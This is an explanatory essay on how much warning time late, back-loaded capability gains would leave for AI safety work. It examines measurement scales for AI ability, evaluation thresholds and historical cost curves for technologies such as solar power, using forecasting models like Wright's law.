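# How Much Warning Time Late-Arriving Capability Gains Leave for AI Safety Work

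## The question and the argument behind it

In the study of AI risk, warning time is the period between the first credible sign that AI systems are gaining a dangerous ability and the point at which that ability could cause severe harm unless someone adds new safeguards. Such abilities include helping a novice make a biological weapon and breaking into the computers that run a power grid. Safeguards take time to build, so the shorter the warning, the more of this work people must do before they see the danger. One reason to expect a short warning is that some long technology projects in the past seem to have made most of their progress near the end.

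Such a project can look far from its goal for most of its life and then finish quickly. For example, a hypothetical ten-year project might be only a tenth of the way to its goal after eight years. An observer who extrapolates in a straight line would expect it to take another 72 years, but it finishes in two. The forecast is wrong because it assumes a constant pace, even though the observer's data and arithmetic are correct.

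Even people inside a project can badly misjudge how close it is to success. Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, recalls that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. The brothers flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. These cases show that working on a problem every day does not guarantee seeing the solution coming. But two anecdotes picked for their irony prove little about technology in general, and they concern what experts expected rather than how fast the work advanced.

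### The four premises

Applied to AI, the worry becomes an argument with four premises:

1. Long technology projects make most of their gains late.
2. AI development resembles those projects in the relevant way.
3. Dangerous abilities become visible only when AI systems are already near the danger level, meaning the level at which an ability could cause severe harm without new safeguards.
4. Safety work needs more time than then remains, and people cannot do most of it beforehand.

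If all four hold, safety work that waits for visible danger comes too late.

The word "near" in the third premise refers to a distance in ability. Converting that distance into time requires the speed of progress, which the first two premises supply. Suppose a dangerous ability is scored on a scale where 100 marks the danger level, and tests give their first credible sign at 80. If systems then gain 5 points a year, the warning lasts four years. If they gain 20 points a year, it lasts one. Back-loaded progress, in which more than a proportionate share of the gains comes in the last part of the period, therefore shortens the warning even when the tests are no worse. A strong premise can also sometimes make up for a weak one. Perfectly steady progress would still give little notice if tests registered nothing below 98, while very sensitive tests could give useful notice even of a rapid finish.

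For AI to resemble other technologies in the "relevant way", its gains must bunch up just before the danger level, wherever that is. AI may not meet this condition. A project to build a flying machine has a goal that everyone can recognize when the builders reach it. AI development has no agreed finish, and the danger level for hacking may come at quite a different point from the danger level for weapons design. If a danger level comes halfway through development, the late rush happens after it, and the history of late rushes doesn't help predict how much warning people get.

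Visibility depends largely on evaluation, the structured testing of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Evaluators might give a model programming tasks that take human professionals seconds, minutes or hours, and record which ones it completes reliably. They might also run an "uplift study", which measures how much more a would-be attacker could do with the model than without it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers and regulators use such measurements as thresholds, some as early warnings and others as red lines. Much of the work goes into ensuring that the results are meaningful, because a test score can overstate or understate what the model would do outside the laboratory.

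Alignment researchers try to make a model use its abilities in line with what people intend. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, that the mathematical objective used in training often captures only part of what developers want. For instance, a developer may train a model to predict the next word of a text while hoping for an assistant that gives accurate and useful answers. Alignment researchers look for training methods that close this gap, and for ways to check that good behaviour in training persists once the model is in use. In the argument about warning time, evaluation produces the warning, but it is slow work that someone has to finish before the warning can arrive. Alignment work mostly uses the time left after the warning.

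The conclusion challenges what many developers have promised to do, which is roughly to wait for evidence. Their published safety frameworks contain "if-then commitments" to add stated protections if a model reaches a stated level of a dangerous ability. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. There are respectable reasons for tying action to evidence. The same assessment describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

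*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues for acting early, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability is substantially worse than building evaluations too soon. This argument is persuasive for evaluations, whose burden is small compared with the harms at issue. It does not settle whether to take steps with greater downsides, such as withholding a useful model from the public. For those decisions, the length of the warning matters a great deal.

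### Warning time, lead time and response time

A warning of a given length is not all usable. Someone has to notice the sign, believe it and decide to act, and the clock runs meanwhile. Lead time is what remains for safety work after that delay:

lead time = warning time − time lost to recognition and decision

Response time is how long safety work takes, from the decision to act until the safeguards are ready. Safeguards are ready in time only if response time is no longer than lead time.

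Suppose a test gives the first credible sign of a dangerous ability 18 months before systems reach the danger level. The developer and the authorities spend 5 months arguing over whether the result is sound and what to do about it. That leaves a lead time of 13 months. If the safeguards take 20 months to build, they arrive 7 months late.

Faster decisions alone would not have been enough in this case. If everyone had believed the test on the first day, the lead time would have been the full 18 months, and the safeguards would still have come 2 months late. They would have been ready in time if a more sensitive test had given the sign 7 months earlier, or if 7 months of the work had been finished in advance, cutting the response time to 13 months.

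How long recognition takes depends partly on social factors. Yudkowsky centers his essay on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of eight groups of three did nothing about it, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when seated with two actors who feigned indifference. Yudkowsky thinks the students had enough evidence but lacked assurance that others would also take it seriously. A fire alarm provides that assurance, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is. He expects no comparable signal before artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans) arrives, because people will still be able to dispute every earlier sign of it.

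His claim is about general intelligence, which has no agreed test. A narrower ability, such as finding flaws in software, is easier to handle because a developer can say in advance which test result will count as the alarm. An if-then commitment is meant to do this, and so to settle part of the argument before signs of danger appear.

The delay also differs between actors, so a statement about lead time is incomplete unless it specifies who is supposed to act. A developer can change its release plans in weeks. Bengio and colleagues note in their assessment that major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, while the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month. In the example above, a legislature that needed two years to pass a law would have no lead time.

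Another question is how much people can do before any sign appears. Yudkowsky borrows an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that if astronomers spotted an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it that day. Yudkowsky adds that anyone who proposes to wait should be able to produce a schedule showing which tasks begin when. This is a good reply to procrastination, but a weaker one to someone who has tried to draw up the schedule and found that the tasks depend on facts about the future systems. The essay *AI surprise research high value* notes this difficulty, saying that early efforts may fail because it is hard to see so far ahead what needs doing.

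This is why the second half of premise 4 matters so much. If people can do most safety work in advance, the argument amounts to advice to start early, and those who follow it will be ready. If they cannot, even a developer or government that takes the danger seriously from the start may have only 13 months to do 20 months of work.

### Four dates that people often confuse

Talk of "notice" can refer to any of several intervals, depending on which events the speaker has in mind. At least four dates matter for a dangerous ability:

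- the date on which a model with the ability exists inside a developer;
- the date on which a test detects the ability;
- the date on which the public learns of it;
- the date on which the ability becomes widely available, for example in a model that anyone can download.

A capability can exist before anyone detects it, because testers may not have looked for it yet, or not hard enough. Drawing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training, known as elicitation, takes effort, and a half-hearted attempt can miss what the model can do. Once a capability is detected, the developer's choice about what to publish affects when the public learns of it. Leading companies have internal systems that are more capable than the ones they sell, so outsiders who judge the state of AI by products on the market see an earlier stage of it.

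People who worry about misuse have given the most attention to the gap before an ability becomes widely available. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this gap an "adaptation buffer". She argues that the cost of building the very best model keeps rising while the cost of matching any fixed level of performance falls steeply. An ability that first requires a world-class computing cluster may later run on a high-end gaming chip, often within a couple of years. In the meantime, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon have and can prepare. Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer: delaying the ability's spread, or forecasting the ability clearly earlier.

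Bengio and colleagues, in the Singapore Consensus of July 2026, estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the most advanced models by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. They report that scientists broadly expect hacking ability at the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to spread and cause disruption within months. Restricting access to a new model gives defenders time to sort newly discovered software flaws, fix them and distribute the repairs before attackers have the same tools, according to an analysis in Lawfare. Defenders need this time because AI currently speeds up the discovery of flaws much more than it speeds up the careful testing that repairs require.

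The four dates may not fall in the order listed. If a developer releases a model before anyone has found out what it can do, wide availability comes before detection and there is no buffer. Toner mentions the related possibility of a new technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

The relevant interval depends on the danger. If the concern is misuse by outsiders, a model can reach the dangerous level inside a well-guarded company some months before any attacker can use it, which gives defenders those months in addition to the warning time. If the concern is that a model might escape human control, those months help little, because the harm could begin inside the developer as soon as the model has the ability. Toner explicitly excludes this case from her argument. A claim that the world will have "a year's notice" can therefore be true for a bank defending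 its computers but false for the people who train the model.

### Where the empirical question comes from

The research group AI Impacts opened its blog in January 2015. In *The AI Impacts Blog* (2015), Katja Grace listed among the group's founding ideas that the details of AI's arrival matter, since people with seven years to prepare are in a very different position from people with seventy. The following month the group published *Possible Empirical Investigations* (2015), a list of questions it thought might take fairly little effort to resolve. One suggestion was to find past "technological projects with clear long-term goals" and estimate how long each took to achieve its goal to varying degrees.

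Without a clear goal, the investigator has no fixed endpoint against which to measure how far a project had progressed by a given year. The "varying degrees" provide several dates for each project, such as the years in which it was a quarter of the way, halfway and finished. A completion date alone would show how long the project took but not when the gains came.

AI Impacts (2020) lists among its key questions whether to expect advance notice of disruptive change from AI and what that notice would look like. *AI surprise research high value* explains why the answer should change what people do today. If many people will see human-level AI coming, they will take up the most urgent tasks then, so someone acting now does best to choose slow work: building institutions, doing technical research that extra staff cannot speed up, or finding ways to get a clear warning earlier. If hardly anyone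 will see it coming, the few who already expect it should go straight to the most urgent tasks, because nobody else will do them. The essay estimates that less than a person-year of work could substantially clarify several of the relevant historical questions.

A study of past projects can test the claim that gains come late and help show which features of a project go with a late finish. Researchers would need the test records of AI systems to learn whether dangerous abilities become visible early enough, and they would need to ask people who have built safeguards how long that work takes.

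## What it means for progress to come late

Premise 1, that long technology projects make most of their gains late, is neither true nor false until someone specifies what counts as progress, on which scale and up to which end point. With one set of choices a project's gains come late, and with another the same project moves at an even pace. In exact terms, progress is back-loaded if:

gain in the last part ÷ total gain > length of the last part ÷ length of the whole period

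For example, progress was back-loaded if the last fifth of the time brought half of the gains, rather than the fifth that even progress would have brought.

### Exponential growth towards a fixed goal

Suppose engineers have a scanner that reads 1 page a minute, want one that reads 100, and double its speed every two years. They start at 1% of their goal. Each doubling multiplies the share they have reached, f, by two, so n more doublings take it to f × 2ⁿ. They finish when this equals 1, and the number of doublings that takes is log₂(1/f). Therefore:

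time left = log₂(1/f) × doubling time

Starting from 1% of the goal, the engineers need 6.6 doublings, or about 13 years, to reach 100 pages a minute. Halfway through that period the scanner reads 10 pages a minute, so they spend half the time below 10% of the goal. The last doubling, from 50 pages to 100, takes two years and supplies half of the final speed. Someone who drew a straight line through the first half of the record would forecast another 66 years of work, about ten times as long as the engineers actually need.

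On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling is an equal step, the same record becomes a straight line. The project takes 6.6 steps of two years each, and the last fifth of the time brings exactly a fifth of the steps, so progress does not come late. Both scales are valid. An office manager with a room full of paper cares about pages per minute, and by that measure most of the benefit did come at the end. The engineers may have found each doubling about as hard as the one before, in which case the logarithmic scale describes their work better.

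Under this formula, the time remaining does not depend on the project's age. A project at 10% of its goal has 3.3 doublings left, which take more than six years if the doubling time is two years, but only 13 months if it is four months. The hypothetical ten-year project described earlier was 10% of the way to its goal after eight years. If it grew exponentially throughout, it doubled about every seven months and began at a hundred-thousandth of its goal.

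### How the shape of the curve changes the finish

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes several kinds of growth with one equation:

rate of growth = k × Aʳ

Here A is the level reached so far and k is a constant. If r is 0, the level has no effect on the pace and the curve is a straight line. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, growth is faster than exponential and follows a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. Subtracting a braking term from the exponential equation gives an S-shaped (logistic) curve. The term is tiny at first but eventually stops growth at a ceiling.

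The table compares ten-year projects that all start at 1% of their goal. The hyperbola uses r = 2.

| Curve | Share of the goal reached after 5 years | Years left on reaching 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | about 50% | 9.1 |
| S-shaped, goal at 99% of the ceiling | about 50% | 7.4 |
| S-shaped, goal at 50% of the ceiling | 13% | 5.6 |
| Exponential | 10% | 5.0 |
| Hyperbolic | 2% | 0.9 |

The two S-shaped rows assume the same pattern of growth and differ only in where the goal lies. The last two years bring about half of the gains when the goal is halfway up the curve, but only about 5% when it is near the ceiling, because growth has nearly stopped by then.

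Observers get the least warning from the hyperbolic project. After five years it has covered 2% of the distance, and once it reaches 10% it finishes within eleven months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, and treats the hyperbola as a model that may fit well for a while before factors it leaves out become dominant. A quantity can also eventually overtake every exponential without becoming infinite at any date, for instance if its level A grows at a rate of A × log A.

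Early data often cannot show which of these curves a project is on. As Ord notes, an exponential closely matches the early part of an S-shaped curve. A technology that has doubled steadily to what looks like 10% of the goal may therefore be about three doublings from reaching it, or may level off at 30% of it.

### Jumps, accelerations and slow notice

People sometimes mistake a discontinuity for late progress. A discontinuity is a single advance far above the past trend, such as the Great Eastern steamship's leap in size, and historians measure it by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it delivers at once. It can come at any time, and one in the second year of a twenty-year project may well make the progress front-loaded. Exponential growth is back-loaded without containing any jump. Anyone who knows the doubling time and the goal can predict years ahead when exponential growth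 will reach that goal, whereas a discontinuity, by definition, could not have been predicted from the past trend.

"Acceleration" can mean that a technology gains more units each year, or that its doubling time is getting shorter. Exponential growth accelerates only in the first sense. Back-loaded progress must involve some increase in units per year, because its average pace at the end is higher than its average over the whole period. But a technology can accelerate for years without its progress being back-loaded. On an S-shaped curve, for example, progress speeds up for the first half and then slows down. We therefore can't tell from a field's speedup last year whether its progress will come late unless we also know how far away the goal is.

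Slow notice is different again, because observers cause the apparent delay. An ability may grow at a constant rate while nobody tests for it, or while the only test is so hard that every early version scores zero. The ability then seems to arrive suddenly when a version first scores well. Testers can check for this by running a more sensitive test on old versions of the system. If the old versions improve in a straight line, progress was steady and people noticed it late.

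Better tests give more warning in either case, but how much more depends on the shape of the curve. If progress is exponential, a test that can detect an ability at half the level previously needed adds exactly one doubling time of warning. That is 18 months for the ten-year project in the table, but only four months if the ability doubles every four months.

### Projects without a usable goal

Many technologies, such as computers and batteries, have no level at which improvement is complete. When a technology improves exponentially, the latest doubling always adds as much as all the earlier progress combined. An analyst who measured progress up to 1980 would find that half of the gains came in the last doubling time, and so would one who measured up to 2000. Their finding reflects the end date they chose. To say whether progress came late, they would need a level that matters for reasons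 outside the curve, such as the price at which an electric car becomes cheaper than a petrol one. The danger level in the argument about AI is meant to be a level of this kind, because the possible harm determines it.

An all-or-nothing goal creates the opposite problem. If a historian scores a mathematical proof as 0 until the last step and 1 afterwards, all of the progress comes on the final day. The same would hold for every proof ever written, so Premise 1 would be true but useless. The historian needs a graded quantity that leads to the goal, but the choice of quantity can also mislead. In the essay *General capability* (August 2026), Lewis suggests that an autopilot may need to clear the last fraction of a percent of errors, while any success rate at all might be transformative for scientific breakthroughs.

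Suppose the autopilot fails on 1 landing in 100, the regulator demands 1 in a million, and engineers halve the failure rate every year. The project seems almost done because the success rate is already 99%, but about 13 years of work remain. Most of the progress comes early if it is measured by success rate, and it is even if measured by halvings of the failure rate. For passengers, all the benefit comes at the end, because they cannot use the system until the regulator approves it.

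A third difficulty arises when someone picks the goal after the technology has reached it. If a historian defines the goal as whatever a field has just achieved, a recent burst of progress will always fall at the end of the record. Fields that had their burst early and then stalled will be missing from the sample, because they never reached anything the historian thought worth naming. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson, a former AI researcher, guards against this bias. In 2012 he began asking experienced people how far their parts of the field had come towards human-level ability over the previous twenty years. He asked them to judge each field as people had conceived it at the start of that period, because one can always look back and define areas in which progress has been great. Any study of premise 1 would also do well to use goals that somebody wrote down at the start.

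### What five percent of the way to human-level AI means

Hanson himself guessed that the field had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level AI in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration. He inferred that it was probably at least a century away at current rates. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* later made the same constant-rate extrapolation from the answers of about 15 experts Hanson had asked, and got a median of 372 years from 2020. The method gave 36 years when applied to a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers.

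The survey answers also varied with experience. Answers from researchers with less than ten years in their area implied a wait of 24 years, while answers from those with at least twenty years, a group of only eight people, implied 142. If progress had been steady and everyone had judged it alike, experience would have made no difference. Progress that sped up in recent years would produce this pattern, because veterans include the slow early years in their averages and newcomers have seen only the fast recent ones. AI Impacts mentions this explanation, but also that newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress in their area was accelerating.

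These forecasts all have a more basic weakness, because nobody told the experts what they were taking a percentage of. Suppose an expert says that the field has gone from almost nothing to 5% of the way in twenty years. If progress is linear, the finish is 380 years off. If the underlying quantity doubles every five years, only 4.3 doublings remain and the finish is 22 years off. The expert may have meant either of these, or may have been using a logarithmic scale, on which 5% means something else.

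### Lewis's argument that AI ability has no scale

If Lewis is right, better surveys would not solve the problem, because no available measure of AI ability has units of equal size. He argues that judging how much progress came when requires an interval scale, on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of warming.

The reason is that each type of scale allows different transformations. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the standard classification of scales to AI. An ordinal scale records only which of two things is greater, so it can be relabelled in any way that preserves the order. An interval scale can only be shifted and stretched, as in the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Back-loading is a claim about the ratio of two gains, which shifting or stretching the scale doesn't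 change. Taking logarithms preserves the order but changes the ratio, as the scanner example showed. The question of whether most of the gains came late therefore has no answer on an ordinal scale. The formula for time left requires an interval scale with a true zero, because "1% of the goal" is meaningless without one.

Lewis describes two links between a test score and what people want to know: one from the score to the skill the test samples, and another from that skill to the ability people care about. Loose links are enough for ranking. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4. But we wouldn't conclude that the first pupil is 50% better, because a claim about the size of a gap needs both links to be almost as tight as a law of nature.

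Ordinary AI benchmarks, which report the share of a set of tasks that a model completes, fail on this point. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* illustrates this with FrontierMath, a set of 300 difficult mathematics problems. A new model that scores 20 percentage points higher has solved 60 more problems. Its score would be the same whether it had become much better at mathematics or had acquired one skill that let it solve 60 similar problems.

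Other measures have real units, but not units of capability. Chess ratings can be converted into odds of winning, but the best engines never lose to humans, which would make their odds infinite, and few people would call them infinitely better at chess. Computing efficiency also has real units, and Ord notes that recent models of AI progress often use it because that avoids the hard question of how to measure intelligence. Yet Lewis points out that a tenfold gain in efficiency need not make a system ten times as capable. If ability were proportional to the length of task a model can complete, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress before it.

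The most ambitious attempt at a general scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, named after the research group that maintains it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which combines many benchmarks into one number for each model:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the result into a score between 0% and 100%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores.

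Lewis objects that the chosen S-curve determines the size of the gaps. On a benchmark with α set to 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27% is one unit below it, so they are three units apart. A different curve would give a different gap, and he notes that the existing scores fit a clipped straight line about equally well. He considers this a fairly minor problem because the broad trend would survive. The more serious problem is the assumption that every benchmark, whether it tests chess puzzles or programming, follows a curve of the same shape. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models.

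The benchmarks also change with the models, since designers build new tests to tell the latest systems apart. The index shows AI progress speeding up in 2024, around when companies introduced models trained to reason step by step. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time. Lewis finds that benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, which could make a steady trend look like an acceleration. He concedes that this evidence is far from conclusive, and a real acceleration measured with sharper tests could look the same.

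*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* presents a statistical framework in which GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 may be about double GPT-4's lead over GPT-3. Many people had felt that the later step was the smaller one. The disagreement matters for premise 1 because the gains in that period came disproportionately with the later model if the framework is right, but with the earlier one if the popular impression is right. Lewis thinks that the sizes of these gaps mostly reflect the modellers' assumptions, so the index cannot settle the disagreement.

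Safety policy can run into the same difficulty. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common trigger for AI that automates AI research, based on the rate of progress. The procedure is to quantify AI progress, establish a baseline trend and check whether a new model breaks it. On Lewis's view, there is no uniquely correct way to quantify progress, and two reasonable indexes could give different answers about whether a model broke the trend. If companies agreed in advance to use one index as a convention, it could still be a useful alarm even if its units were not equal in size.

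### What remains, and how readers replied

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* accepts benchmarks for roughly ranking models and for recording when a model can first do a particular task, but rejects them as support for statements such as "we're more than halfway to superhuman coding skills". People can rank some large gaps without a scale. Lewis observes, for example, that the United States is further from North Korea in democracy than from Iceland. But people cannot reliably compare many small gaps, or say that one gap is three times another.

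The comments on Lewis's essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, qualify its argument more than they oppose it. One reader wrote that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with him. Another objected that temperature is less simple than he implies. Thermometers that rely on different physical effects match only at the points where people make them match, and cooling something by one degree is much harder near absolute zero than at room temperature. Scientists manage by building models that predict the outcomes they need and checking them continually. This reader considered "how capable is AI?" too broad a question, and preferred to ask how likely a model is to help a bioterrorist produce a new virus, or to solve a problem that takes a skilled person a week. That is sensible advice for safety testing, but without a general scale, no one can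 claim that most gains in overall AI ability come late.

A third commenter argued that Epoch's index and the length of task a model can complete measure the same thing in different units, so that linear growth in one is exponential growth in the other. Lewis himself says that the two graphs are essentially the same, with one axis transformed. This weakens premise 1, because the same history shows steady progress on one graph and progress concentrated near the end on the other. A fourth reader described a way around the problem, in which a panel of experts estimates the probability that AI is close to a defined threshold, since probabilities have a clear scale. But this reader admitted that choosing the threshold raises the same difficulty.

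It may be more constructive to build better scales. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) uses the example of the thermometer, whose makers chose familiar reference points, the freezing and boiling of water, and then defined what a difference between two readings means. It also warns that scales for different domains do not share a unit, so a gain in remembering numbers cannot be converted into a gain in monitoring one's own thinking. Separate scales might be enough for estimating warning time, since the danger levels for hacking and for weapons design are also separate.

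### Premise 1 in terms of dates

The date on which an ability reaches a given level is the same on any scale that ranks the levels in the same order. The scanner first read 10 pages a minute on the same date whether the engineers plot pages or doublings. The time between two such dates is measured in months and years, which have equal units and a true zero.

To be usable, premise 1 must therefore be about the time between a recognizable precursor and the danger level. A precursor is a named task that systems can do some time before they become dangerous. For hacking, the precursor might be finding and exploiting a known type of flaw in a small program, and the danger level might be breaking into a well-defended power company without human help. If a model first reaches the precursor in March of one year and another first reaches the danger level in November of the next, the interval is 20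 months, whichever scale is used to measure progress. Researchers can collect such intervals from the history of other technologies without deciding what share of the total progress fell within them.

Evaluators have to choose the precursor in advance, as they do the goal, because with hindsight they can nearly always find an earlier achievement that makes the interval look as long or as short as they like. The precursor also has to come before the goal, which is not guaranteed, because models sometimes solve harder problems while failing easier ones. If a model could break into the power company before any model had passed the precursor test, the test would give no warning. Evaluators can reduce that risk by watching several precursors.

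Whether an interval is short enough to count as "late" depends on the work that has to fit into it. Twenty months, minus the time it takes to recognize the gains and decide how to respond, is too little for a safeguard that takes three years to build but may be plenty for one that takes six months.

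## What cost and performance records of many technologies show

A performance curve shows a technology's cost or performance over time, or against the total quantity produced. Most of the dozens of curves that researchers have collected fit a steady percentage rate of improvement over periods of ten to forty years. Among the exceptions, improvement in computing and communication has sped up over the past century and more, while some parts of a computer have improved more slowly since about 2000.

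Solar power is a real case where, as with the scanner, the scale determines whether steady percentage gains count as late. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put the cost of solar electricity at about a ten-thousandth of what it was in 1957. It fell by a factor of about 1,000 up to 2005 and has fallen by a factor of 10 since. About 99.9% of the progress came before 2005 when measured in dollars saved per unit of electricity, but 90% came afterwards when measured in electricity per dollar. Measured in factors of ten, a quarter of the progress came in the last 30% of the time, which is close to even.

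Regardless of this choice, the records can still show whether the percentage rate rises as a technology matures. If it does, the final stretch will take less time than the earlier data imply, and people who extrapolate the trend will get less warning than they expect.

### The Performance Curve Database

Much of the evidence comes from the Performance Curve Database, which Béla Nagy and collaborators built at the Santa Fe Institute. It lists the unit cost of each product by year, usually with the quantity produced. The products include chemicals, computer hardware, energy, household appliances and food.

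Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used records of 62 of these technologies, covering 10 to 39 years each. They took the data from research articles, government reports and market research, and adjusted all costs for inflation. They included a series only if the unit kept the same function throughout and the cost and production figures ran for at least ten years without a gap. Beyond that, they used whatever they could find, so the collection is lopsided. Many of the chemical series, for example, come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group and end around that year.

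### Which formula forecasts best

Nagy and colleagues compared six formulas for predicting costs. The best known is a generalisation of Moore's law, after Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. In its general form, the law holds that cost falls by the same percentage every year:

cost = B × e^(−mt)

Here t is time in years, B is the cost at the start and m is the annual rate of decline. The main rival is Wright's law. Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, from a study of aeroplane costs, that cost depends on how many units people have made in total:

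cost = B × x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production and w measures how strongly cost responds to it. If w is 0.38, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 23%. Under Moore's law, a technology improves over time regardless of what anyone does. Wright's law is often read as "learning by doing", which would mean that people can make a product cheap sooner by speeding up its production.

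A third formula, Goddard's, uses the current year's production instead of the cumulative total, on the theory that costs fall because of economies of scale. The others are Wright's law with a one-year delay, Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's combination of Wright's and Goddard's laws, and the economist William Nordhaus's combination of Wright's and Moore's laws.

Nagy and colleagues tested the formulas by hindcasting. They picked a past year, fitted each formula to the data available by then, forecast later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They repeated this for all the start and target years that the data allowed.

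Wright's law produced the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's formula did worse over short horizons. The formula by Sinclair and colleagues did worse over long ones, as did Moore's law to a lesser extent. Nordhaus's formula fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. They took this as a sign of overfitting, in which a flexible formula matches chance patterns in the data that do not recur. But forecast errors varied only about a tenth as much between formulas as between technologies.

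Every formula started with a sizeable error, which grew with the length of the forecast. The researchers measured it as the square root of the error in the logarithm of cost, and by that measure it grew about 2.5% a year. For example, from data ending in 2009, they predicted that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The expected error is a factor of two after 11 years and a factor of five or more after 21.

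Moore's and Wright's laws performed so similarly because production in these industries also grew by a roughly steady percentage each year. If cumulative production grows as e^(gt), Moore's law turns into Wright's law with w = m/g. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) gives figures that confirm this for solar panels. Their cost fell at a rate of m = 0.121 a year while cumulative production grew at g = 0.318, so w should be 0.38, and a direct estimate gives the same number. In the paper's test on 51 technologies, Wright's law beat Moore's law only slightly, even though it was given the true later production figures, which a real forecaster would not have.

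To tell the laws apart, researchers need cases in which production sped up or slowed down for reasons unrelated to cost, such as war. Baumgärtner and Farmer cite a study of the Second World War which found that extra demand lowered prices, as Wright's law predicts, but that a simple exponential trend had about the same predictive power. As of November 2026, they consider it an open question which method is best.

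When effort surges, the date a technology reaches a given price depends on whether its cost falls with cumulative production (Wright's law) or with time (Moore's law). Solar production was doubling about every three years when Nagy and colleagues wrote. If it had begun to double every 18 months, the time to reach any given price would have halved under Wright's law but stayed the same under Moore's law.

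### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned Moore's law into a model that also predicts the size of its own errors. Of the 66 technologies they began with, 53 fell in cost at a statistically significant rate. The other 13 included crude oil, petrol, corn and cane sugar, which showed no clear trend, and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Our World in Data publishes all the series in *The cost of 66 different technologies over time*.

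The model is a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost. The drift μ is the average change in y per year, which is negative for an improving technology. The term n(t) is a random shock whose typical size, K, is the technology's volatility. Shocks are permanent in this model, so after a bad year a technology keeps improving at its usual rate from the worse position and does not catch up with the old trend line.

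A forecaster who estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes, and then looks τ years ahead, should expect this error:

variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks, which accumulate each year. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, which has a larger effect on longer forecasts. Good and bad years also tend to come in runs, and accounting for this nearly doubles the variance of long forecasts. With that adjustment, the model correctly predicted how errors grew in more than 6,000 hindcasts of up to 20 years.

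These hindcasts also test whether rates of improvement hold steady. Farmer and Lafond found that errors shrank as they used more years of history, up to the 16 years they could test on a reasonable number of technologies, and by roughly as much as a constant rate implies. If rates usually changed over a technology's life, older data would mislead, and forecasts based on only the last few years would do better. If technologies usually sped up, forecasts would also tend to be too pessimistic. Forecasts more than 11 years ahead instead tended to be slightly too optimistic, though few of the series are long enough to test such horizons.

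### From a cost forecast to an arrival date

The random-walk model also yields a date for reaching a given level. The central estimate is the earlier formula for time left, with a rate of decline in place of a doubling time:

years to target = ln(current cost ÷ target cost) ÷ annual rate of decline

Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Farmer and Lafond estimate a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15 from 33 yearly changes. At that drift, the price would fall to a third of its 2013 level in 11 years (the natural logarithm of 3, which is 1.10, divided by 0.10), so the central estimate is 2024.

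The uncertainty around that date is large. Under their full error formula, the standard deviation of the forecast 11 years ahead is 0.77 in logarithms, which is a factor of about 2.2 in price. At 10% a year, the industry needs nearly eight years to make up a factor of that size. The same formula gives the chance that the price is at or below the target in any given year:

| Year | Chance that modules cost a third of the 2013 price or less |
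|---|---|
| 2018 | 10% |
| 2020 | 25% |
| 2024 | 50% |
| 2031 | 75% |
| 2045 | 90% |

The distribution is lopsided. Delays can be very long, because the true rate of decline may be much lower than the estimate, while an early arrival can come only a few years ahead of schedule. Losing those few years would still remove most of the notice. A planner told only "2024" would not have known about the one-in-ten chance of having five years' notice instead of eleven.

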